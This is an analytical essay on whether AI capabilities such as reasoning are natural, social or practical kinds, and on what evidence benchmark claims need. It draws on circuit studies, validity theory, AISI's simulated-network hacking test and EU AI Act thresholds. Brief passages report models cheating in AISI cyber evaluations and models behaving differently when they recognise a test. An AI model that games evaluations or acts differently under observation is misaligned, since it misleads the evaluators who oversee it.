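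"Reasoning" is a broader category that includes deduction, planning, puzzles and much else. Anyone who uses one reasoning score to predict performance on all of them assumes that something connects them. General capability covers nearly everything a model does, and it is a quantity like IQ, so Serpico's doubts apply to it directly.

### The case for a natural kind

AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and a general score can help predict results on new tests. We would expect both patterns if AI capability were a natural kind, but shared resources and training methods could also produce them.

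In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) applies Boyd's account to the AGI definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. On this view, general intelligence is a set of abilities together with mechanisms that preserve them when conditions change. Reynolds imagines two systems that both retrieve 80% of the facts they need. When evaluators weaken and then remove the systems' outside aids, the first falls to 45% and then 20%, while the second falls only to 70% and then 65%. Reynolds would credit only the second system with a robust ability to retrieve facts.

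Reynolds also says what would count against the theory. It predicts, for example, that if two models reason equally well at first but only one retains what it has learned, that model will do better on new reasoning problems 72 hours later, in a new session with no record of the old one. If it doesn't, the theory is wrong about how memory and reasoning are related.

This prediction will probably fail for ordinary language models. Their internal settings don't change between conversations, so a model that retains nothing from Monday's conversation should be just as good at a new puzzle on Thursday. Reasoning and lasting memory may support each other in people without doing so in models. GPT-5 seems to be an example, since it reasons fairly well but stores no new memories. If the prediction does fail, that would be evidence against a single cluster covering all ten abilities, but a smaller cluster,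 such as one covering mathematics and deduction, could still exist.

Reynolds also makes a more promising prediction, that among systems with nearly equal total scores, those with more stable abilities will do better in real use within six months. If they did, stability would be worth measuring whether or not general intelligence is a natural kind.

### What happens inside the models

Researchers can also look for shared causes directly. They identify a model's "circuit" for a task, meaning the internal parts that matter most for doing it, and compare the circuits for different tasks. They commonly measure overlap by dividing the number of parts in both circuits by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 parts each and share 62, their overlap is 62 ÷ 138, or about 0.45.

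Several results are evidence against each named ability having a single mechanism. *K-MSHC* (2025) found that in Gemma-9B, a small Google model, checking sums and solving word problems shared about 10% of their most important attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text), while checking sums and judging grammar shared about 9%. By this measure, the two arithmetic tasks had hardly more in common than arithmetic and grammar. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared tasks that depend on the rules of language with tasks that use language for something else. Few pairs of tasks had mechanisms that overlapped even moderately, and the tasks about rules didn't overlap more with one another than with the rest.

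A model can use different mechanisms even for variants of one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants from four tasks, including arithmetic and sequence completion, and tested whether the circuit for each variant could account for the model's behaviour on the other. In some pairs, neither circuit could. The median overlap between the two circuits was 0.45 in those pairs and 0.54 in pairs where both circuits passed the test.

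That difference is small. Both figures are far above chance, since each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections and two random selections of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.03. The variants therefore seem to share many connections while also using some of their own. This fits a family of related mechanisms better than either one mechanism or several unrelated ones.

The answer also depends on the size of the components researchers examine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components with circuits made of individual neurons. With one method, the large-component circuits for any two tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models overlapped by at least 0.62, and two quite different tasks had identical circuits. The neuron circuits never overlapped by more than 0.12. Someone could use the first result to argue that a model has one broad ability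 and the second to argue that it has many narrow ones.

Related tasks tended to share more large components, but sometimes they were related by their multiple-choice format. A mechanism for choosing between A, B, C and D might help on twenty "reasoning" tests without being a mechanism for reasoning. The researchers also tested the effect of disabling circuits. When they disabled at least 5% of the large components, performance on most tasks fell about as much from losing another task's circuit as from losing the task's own. When they disabled only the most important 1%, addition depended specifically on its own circuit in most models. This is some evidence that a narrow ability can have its own mechanism.

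Low overlap between the circuits found for two tasks doesn't prove that the abilities are separate. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a circuit found for one task may support the other even if the two circuits share few connections, so researchers should also test what each circuit can do.

A natural kind might not need a single mechanism. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that the same intelligence could come from different mechanisms, so a mechanism is a poor definition of it. We could say the same of reasoning. But if its mechanisms differ, something else has to explain why success at one reasoning task predicts success at another. If the only explanation is that developers train models on both tasks, then grouping them as reasoning depends on what developers do.

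### The case for a social kind

People decide which tasks to call reasoning, and developers then train models to do well on them. If the scores rise together, researchers may take this as evidence that the tasks measure one ability, even though the classification helped to create the pattern. Other developers may then adopt the same tests.

Reynolds expects an AGI test to change the models it measures if governments regulate models that score above some threshold. With a threshold of 85%, companies might aim for 85% in every area instead of 95% in the most important ones. Their models would then have unusually even abilities. A researcher who didn't know about the threshold might conclude that abilities naturally develop together in AI.

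This resembles Hacking's looping effect, with companies and testing organisations in place of clinics, and evaluators as the experts. But the patients in his example learned about the diagnosis and came to see themselves differently. With AI, the effect doesn't require the model to be aware of its classification, because developers respond to the classification by changing the model's training.

Dog breeding is a closer comparison. A kennel club describes the ideal spaniel, and breeders choose which dogs to mate. The dogs know nothing about the description, but after enough generations its traits occur together. Human preferences created this cluster of traits, and shared ancestry and genes now maintain it. Training towards reasoning benchmarks could likewise give models a mechanism that they use for many kinds of reasoning, in which case a social process would have produced a natural kind.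 But the training could instead give them a separate trick for each benchmark.

Some models may also respond more directly. Their training data include discussions of benchmarks and earlier models, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. This is closer to the case of multiple personality, though the model need not have any view of itself.

### A practical category

Capability might instead be a practical category, real enough to measure but with boundaries that depend on what people want to do. *Capabilities* (2024) lists several features of capabilities, including that they come in degrees and serve some goal or interest. A language model can produce meaningless strings of letters very reliably, but nobody lists this among its capabilities because nobody needs it.

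Horsepower measures what an engine can do, regardless of how it works. A petrol engine and an electric motor work quite differently, but both can produce 100 horsepower, and an engineer can use that figure to calculate how fast a car will climb a hill. The ability to add is similar. It may have different causes in different models, but a shopkeeper who knows that a model can add still knows what to expect from it.

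General capability is more like physical fitness. A marathon runner has more endurance than a weightlifter but less strength, and we can't say who is fitter until we decide how much each matters. A fitness score can still help a doctor predict who will recover well from surgery. Van der Maas and colleagues, whom Serpico quotes, compare g with health. Doctors can assess health even though it has no particular location in the body and no genes of its own.

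People also choose how broad a practical category should be. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) tries to classify AI systems by function and finds that "predictors" would include medical risk calculators, matchmaking algorithms, facial recognition and military targeting software. We can keep describing the function more precisely to get smaller groups. Nothing in the systems determines where to stop, but a hospital choosing software has good reason to stop at medical risk calculators.

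Some philosophers would say this is true of natural kinds too. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, argues that recent theories give human interests so large a role that these theories no longer fit the traditional view of kinds as independent of us. Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about 'natural kinds'*, argues that each recent theory covers only some of the kinds scientists use, and proposes a method for studying kinds instead of another definition. An evaluator can apply this method by asking what a grouping of tasks is useful for and what makes it useful.

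### What would settle the question

Some findings would favour one view over the others.

| Finding | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Training on some reasoning tasks improves other reasoning tasks, but not unrelated tasks of similar difficulty | Reasoning is a natural kind |
| In models from many developers, disabling one mechanism harms most reasoning tasks and little else | Reasoning is a natural kind |
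| Scores rise together only on tests that developers train towards | The grouping is social and has few causes inside the models |
| Models succeed at the same useful tasks by different methods, and success on some tasks doesn't predict success on the rest | The grouping is a practical category |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether reasoning is a natural kind. The mechanisms models use for different reasoning tasks partly overlap, but the overlap doesn't closely follow the names people give to those tasks. Researchers may eventually find natural kinds that cut across those names. For example, a model might use the same mechanism to keep track of which object has which property in both logic puzzles and stories. General capability is a much weaker candidate, because existing evidence can't separate a common mechanism from the common effects of better resources and training. Until someone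 finds such a mechanism, it is safer to treat a general score as a summary of performance across tasks.

### Why a social kind need not be arbitrary

A measure of a social kind can't simply mean whatever its makers want. Mason (2020), in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, argues against the view that social kinds are unreal because they depend on minds. Khalidi makes a similar point by comparing social kinds to tigers, which couldn't exist without life but are no less real for that.

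Inflation, for example, couldn't exist without people who buy and sell, but it can exist without anyone noticing it. To measure it, statisticians have to choose which goods to include and how much each should count. If the price of bread rises by 10% and rents rise by 2%, a household that spends half its money on each faces inflation of 6%, while one that spends 80% on rent and 20% on bread faces 3.6%. Each figure is correct for that household, though neither is the one true rate.

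The weights depend on what people buy, so they aren't arbitrary. If a typical household spends 30% of its money on rent, an index of its cost of living that gives rent a weight of 60% is wrong. An index for pensioners can use different weights without contradicting the first one. Statisticians also have to revise their lists of goods as people buy new products, and a government could make inflation look lower by subsidising only the goods on the list. Benchmark designers face similar problems when models take on new kinds of work or developers train towards a test.

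An index of AI capability could weight capabilities by how often each comes up at work, as Artificial Analysis' professional indices do. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need a different index, since the most dangerous requests may be very rare.

Inflation is easier to measure than capability in one important respect, because statisticians can compare spending on bread and rent in money, whereas scores for coding and tact have no common unit. An evaluator could avoid part of this problem by reporting the share of real requests that a model completes successfully. They would still have to decide whether correcting a spelling mistake should count as much as preparing a tax return, but they could do so without an idea of intelligence, for example by weighting each task by the time it would save.

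## When does a capability evaluation support the claim made from it?

Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions about income tax correctly. An accountant might conclude that it can prepare tax returns, its developer might advertise its legal reasoning, and a journalist might write that it is cleverer than an accountant. All three rely on the same score, but each claim needs different evidence to support it.

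Psychologists have developed three main accounts of construct validity. The accounts differ on what evidence of validity must show, and on how much it matters if AI capability isn't a natural kind.

### Expected relations

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 to deal with traits such as anxiety, for which nobody has a perfect measure to check a new test against. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its nomological network, the set of laws that relate it to other constructs and to things people can observe. To validate a test of legal reasoning, researchers would predict what its scores should correlate with, such as scores on other tests of legal reasoning and success at drafting contracts, and what they should be unrelated to, perhaps skill at describing photographs. Results that match these predictions support both the test and the theory behind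 it.

AI benchmarks often do badly on such checks. Capability labels such as reasoning and knowledge overlap, and Desai and colleagues found the opposite problem among 39 safety benchmarks, where tests that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked models differently. Benchmarks with the same format or task structure sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

Cronbach and Meehl's account doesn't require capability to be a natural kind. The expected relations can hold for any reason, for example because most developers train their models on similar material. But relations that depend on developers' habits may change when those habits change, so researchers would have to keep checking them.

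### An argument for each use

Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it. Michael Kane later developed this idea into a practical method, in which an evaluator writes down every step from the answers to the final decision and looks for evidence for each one.

In the tax example, the answers must first have been marked correctly. The score must then generalise to other questions of the same kind. If the developer drew the 200 questions at random from a large collection, the model would probably get between 86% and 94% of the whole collection right. Next, the accountant has to judge from the model's answers how well it would prepare returns for real clients, who lose receipts and forget to mention second jobs. Finally, the accountant has to decide whether to file the model's returns without checking them, which depends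 on how much mistakes cost.

This method works whether or not capability is a natural kind, but whether it is one affects how much evidence the accountant needs. If one underlying ability produced both good answers and good tax returns, the answers would be strong evidence about the returns. Without a reason to believe in such an ability, the accountant should try the model on some real returns.

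Messick also treated the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Critics reply that this makes validity too broad, because a thermometer is no less accurate even if a school foolishly cancels a football match because of its reading.

### An attribute that causes the scores

In 2004 Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a simpler and stricter definition of validity. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A correlation between the attribute and the scores isn't enough. Taller people tend to weigh more, so bathroom scale readings correlate with height. If everyone had exactly the same build, the correlation would be perfect, but the scale would still measure weight.

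If general capability is only a summary of many separate abilities, no test can validly measure it in this sense, however well the test predicts other results. Borsboom accepted a similar consequence for human intelligence when he, van der Maas and Kan argued that g might be an index with no causal role. Narrow abilities may be easier to measure validly, since researchers might find, for example, the mechanism a model uses to add.

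This account requires the attribute to be a single property that varies from model to model and affects their scores. The attribute doesn't have to be a natural kind. Height, for example, causes the readings on a tape measure without sorting people into kinds.

The definition also seems too broad. The computing power a developer uses for training exists, and differences in it cause differences in benchmark scores, so a mathematics benchmark would be a valid measure of computing power under the definition as stated. Borsboom and colleagues could answer that validation also requires a theory of how test-takers produce their answers, and that computing power affects the answers only through what the model has learned. But the evaluator then has to explain what the model learned, which is what the benchmark was supposed to reveal.

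### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best of the three for language models, partly because the causal account requires too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers have found internal mechanisms connected with narrow things such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but they have not convincingly found any for something as broad as reasoning.

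A supporter of the causal account could accept this and conclude that we should stop saying benchmarks measure capabilities. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because people use such language to describe and predict what models do, and it can be useful whatever exists inside them. A supporter could instead say that a capability is just a pattern of behaviour. But a model's behaviour on reasoning tasks doesn't cause its behaviour on tasks about other people's beliefs. That leaves only the correlations between them, which Cronbach and Meehl's account already uses.

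Freiesleben instead objects that Messick and Kane's method helps an evaluator defend a conclusion about reasoning but gives little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Freiesleben therefore sees the accounts as partly complementary, and expects Messick and Kane's ideas to become more useful when attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. This has arguably happened already, since governments and companies use capability tests to make safety decisions.

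Borsboom and colleagues object that few psychological terms have a network detailed enough to identify them. Suppose the network for reasoning specifies only that it correlates with working memory and not with emotional intelligence. An arithmetic test might fit that description as well as a reasoning test. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have sparse networks because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests, while AI researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same models.

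This reply is only partly convincing, because running more benchmarks doesn't add independent models. Newer models also tend to be better at nearly everything, so two constructs that are unrelated in the network may correlate strongly across models of different ages. The prediction that they won't correlate would then fail even if both tests were good.

Borsboom and colleagues also insist that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that if reasoning has real causes, they should produce the expected correlations, so finding those correlations is at least necessary. If it has no such causes, the correlations still partly justify using the word "reasoning". This is a reasonable defense of using the word to predict what a model will do. It doesn't justify saying that a model failed a task because it reasons badly, since a name for a pattern of results can't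 explain one of those results. Block and Dworkin made the same complaint about intelligence.

Different accounts can serve different purposes. The developer who advertises legal reasoning needs something like a nomological network to say what the phrase means. A trial on real returns would answer the accountant's question directly, without such a network.

### How much evidence benchmark papers provide

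In their review of 445 benchmark papers, Bean and colleagues also recorded what evidence of validity each paper gave. They started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and discarded most of them using a keyword search and a language model. Human experts then chose and reviewed the final set.

About 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition of what their benchmark measured, 37% gave a contested one, and 22% gave none. A benchmark with a contested definition can still be useful, because readers can see which meaning the designer chose. Without a definition, they have to guess, and they may assume that "reasoning" means what it would mean for a person.

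| What the paper provided | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

Cronbach and Meehl would want a benchmark compared with similar benchmarks, and comparing it with a realistic setting supports Kane's inference from test performance to real work. Each comparison was missing from roughly two thirds of the papers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only material that happened to be available.

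The review has limits too. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on an index where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out tests that companies and institutes release outside conferences, including some of the most influential.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to show how a claim can go beyond its evidence. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems, although models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data had included the originals. They ask for more care when people move from claims about "math problems" to claims about "logical reasoning". The questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model might fail one because it misread the question or miscalculated, even if its logic was sound.

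### Starting from the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, recommends that evaluators begin with the claim they want to make and then ask what evidence it needs. Some claims are about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as the share of tax returns without errors. Others are about a construct, such as reasoning. Evaluators can also measure one criterion to support a claim about another, as when they use exam answers to predict the quality of tax returns.

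The framework divides validity into five parts. For the tax test, content validity means that the questions cover the kinds of tax problem the claim is about. Criterion validity means that scores agree with an outcome such as the number of errors in returns. Construct validity, used here in a narrower sense than usual, means that the test fits the theory of the attribute it is supposed to measure. External validity means that the result holds in other settings, such as another country or a year with new tax rules. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores.

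A claim doesn't depend equally on all five. The accountant mainly needs criterion and external validity. The journalist who calls the model cleverer than an accountant needs a theory of cleverness and a reason to think the questions have measurement invariance, meaning that they measure cleverness the same way in people and models.

In *AI Construct Lexis*, Salaudeen, Dorner and colleagues have begun to map the constructs that AI researchers use and the tests and behaviours connected to them. They eventually want to build a nomological network for AI. They aim to represent current thinking in the field, and their demonstration uses a network implied by papers from a 2024 conference. Such a map could show researchers where they use one word for different things. But it would also record any ordinary meanings they have carried into their papers, so researchers would still need test results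 to check whether its relations hold in models.

### From one simulated network to a claim about intelligence

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, called Zero Energy, in which the models had to gain administrative control of the network's research section. AISI gave them no hints and, unlike in earlier tests, had not deliberately planted a way in.

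GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical problem ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff watching it.

People could use these results to support claims of very different breadth.

| Claim about GPT-6.2 Astra | Further evidence it needs |
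|---|---|
| It can take control of this simulated network under these conditions | Records showing that it succeeded in a way the test allowed |
| It can usually do the same to other well-protected networks that nobody is watching | Results from many networks with different designs |
| It can do this to real companies | Tests with active defenders, and evidence about how an attacker would gain access to the network and get round the model's safeguards |
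| It has critical cyber capability | A definition of "critical", and results for whatever the definition includes |
| It is more capable overall than GPT-5.6 Sol | Results in other fields, and a reason for the weight each receives |
| It is more intelligent than GPT-5.6 Sol | A definition of intelligence, and a reason to accept that definition |

Even the narrowest claim needs checking, because a successful result alone doesn't establish that a model did the intended task. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For Zero Energy, AISI monitored the models separately to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

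Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network. If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in every run only about one time in 20, so a much lower rate is unlikely. But all 12 runs used the same network. A model that could defeat only one well-protected network in ten might still have succeeded 12 times out of 12 if AISI happened to build one it could defeat. To learn about well-protected networks in general, AISI would need to test the model on more networks, and more runs on this one wouldn't help much.

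The setting also differed from most companies. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services or real users, its software updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI had switched off one standard form of protection for technical reasons. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave the models more initial access than it intended, though no login credentials. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The Evaluation Card that Jo and Wilson propose would be a good place to list such conditions beside the score.

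Turning off the safeguards doesn't weaken the claim about capability. On Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, a model that refuses a task isn't trying to do it, and AISI wanted to know what would happen if the model tried. However, a test without safeguards is weaker evidence for any claim about what a member of the public could do with the released product.

AISI also considers the results a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the model might all improve the results. This is compatible with the warnings about the setting, because a model that can do more on Zero Energy than it did may still fail against a network with a good security team.

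Knowledge about real networks can help justify applying simulation results to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Given the security practices his agency commonly sees, he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. Haigh makes a careful version of Kane's argument, since he gives a separate reason for applying the results to real networks and limits his conclusion to what that reason supports.

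Tests on real systems provide more direct evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels don't closely match what is difficult for it. The results suggest large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored between 14% and 17% in the easy, medium and hard categories. They also suggest that perfect success on one simulation doesn't carry over to every task.

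### What "critical" adds

OpenAI classifies its models by how dangerous their abilities could be. Under this scheme, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

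Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second condition, because the models received only a goal and had to work out how to reach it. AISI considers the result support for OpenAI's rating. Since either condition is enough, a model could deserve the rating without solving Irregular's Elite challenges. Someone could still object that one simulated network isn't the same as "targets", or ask how new a strategy has to be. Security specialists would have to judge such questions, but they would be judging attacks and defences, which requires no idea of intelligence.

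The amount of evidence a rating needs also depends on its purpose. In August 2026, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, and it strengthened its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, it later gave the model that rating. Evidence too weak to prove that a model is dangerous may still justify precautions if wrongly treating the model as safe would do much more harm than taking unnecessary precautions. A company should need stronger evidence to advertise the same model as the best security tester on the market.

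To claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent than GPT-5.6 Sol, a person has to choose a meaning for "intelligent". AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. Many people would call this intelligent in a person. Gignac and Szodorai could count it as evidence of artificial intelligence too, since they define intelligence by success on new problems. Someone who thinks intelligence includes social competence would want to know how the models deal with people. Running Zero Energy another hundred times wouldn't resolve that disagreement. If a person uses the ordinary meaning of intelligence, their claim relies on it even though the test did not.

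### Capability thresholds in European law

Lawmakers have to use claims about capability to decide who must follow which rules. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The official text on EUR-Lex changes the definition of a safety component and adds definitions for smaller companies, but leaves the definitions concerning general-purpose models unchanged.

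Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the current definition of a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Anyone applying this definition has to decide how well a model must perform a task to count as competent, and which tasks count as distinct. Writing code and repairing code could be one task or two, and an index might likewise put them in the same category or separate ones.

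In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested a more definite test, which treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers) and can generate language, or images or video from text. But the Commission made exceptions for models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, so a regulator still needs some idea of generality to recognise them.

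Under the Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities at least equal those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition doesn't mention impact. The Act covers harm in its definition of systemic risk. A systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

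A definition that compares models with the most advanced ones can stop covering a model whose abilities have not changed. Suppose a model is among the most advanced in 2024 and can help people carry out serious cyberattacks. By 2026, other models are far ahead of it. Read literally, the definition no longer covers the older model, although it may be just as dangerous to a company with poor security. A fixed standard, such as success at a specified harmful task, would not change as other models improved.

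It is also hard to decide which models are the most advanced. If one leads in coding and another in biology, a regulator has to compare them field by field or choose weights for combining the fields. A new model might match the leader in biology but fall far behind in coding, and the definition doesn't specify whether that model counts as one of the most advanced.

The Act avoids some of this difficulty with a presumption about computing. Under the rule adopted in 2024, a model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless there is reason to think otherwise, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

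operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training it on 8 trillion tokens instead would take about 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below it, although the two resulting models might be almost equally capable.

Computing power isn't a measure of capability on Borsboom and colleagues' account, because the computing that goes into a model causes its capability, rather than the reverse. On Kane's account, the presumption can still be a reasonable basis for deciding which models to examine first. Regulators can estimate computing power before a model is finished, and a developer can't lower it by making the model do badly on a test. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so the threshold will miss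 a growing number of capable models unless officials revise it. Under the 2024 rules, the Commission can change the threshold or classify a model below it as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

Counting operations requires no judgement about which abilities matter, although someone had to choose the 10²⁵ threshold. Applying the terms "significant generality", "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk" does require such a judgement, but it needn't be about intelligence. An official could use the Act's list of harms to identify the abilities that might cause them, then compare models on each ability. This would be better than asking which model is cleverest, which relies on the ordinary concept of intelligence. A model that equalled the leaders at cyberattacks would then meet the standard, even if it was much worse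 at mathematics.
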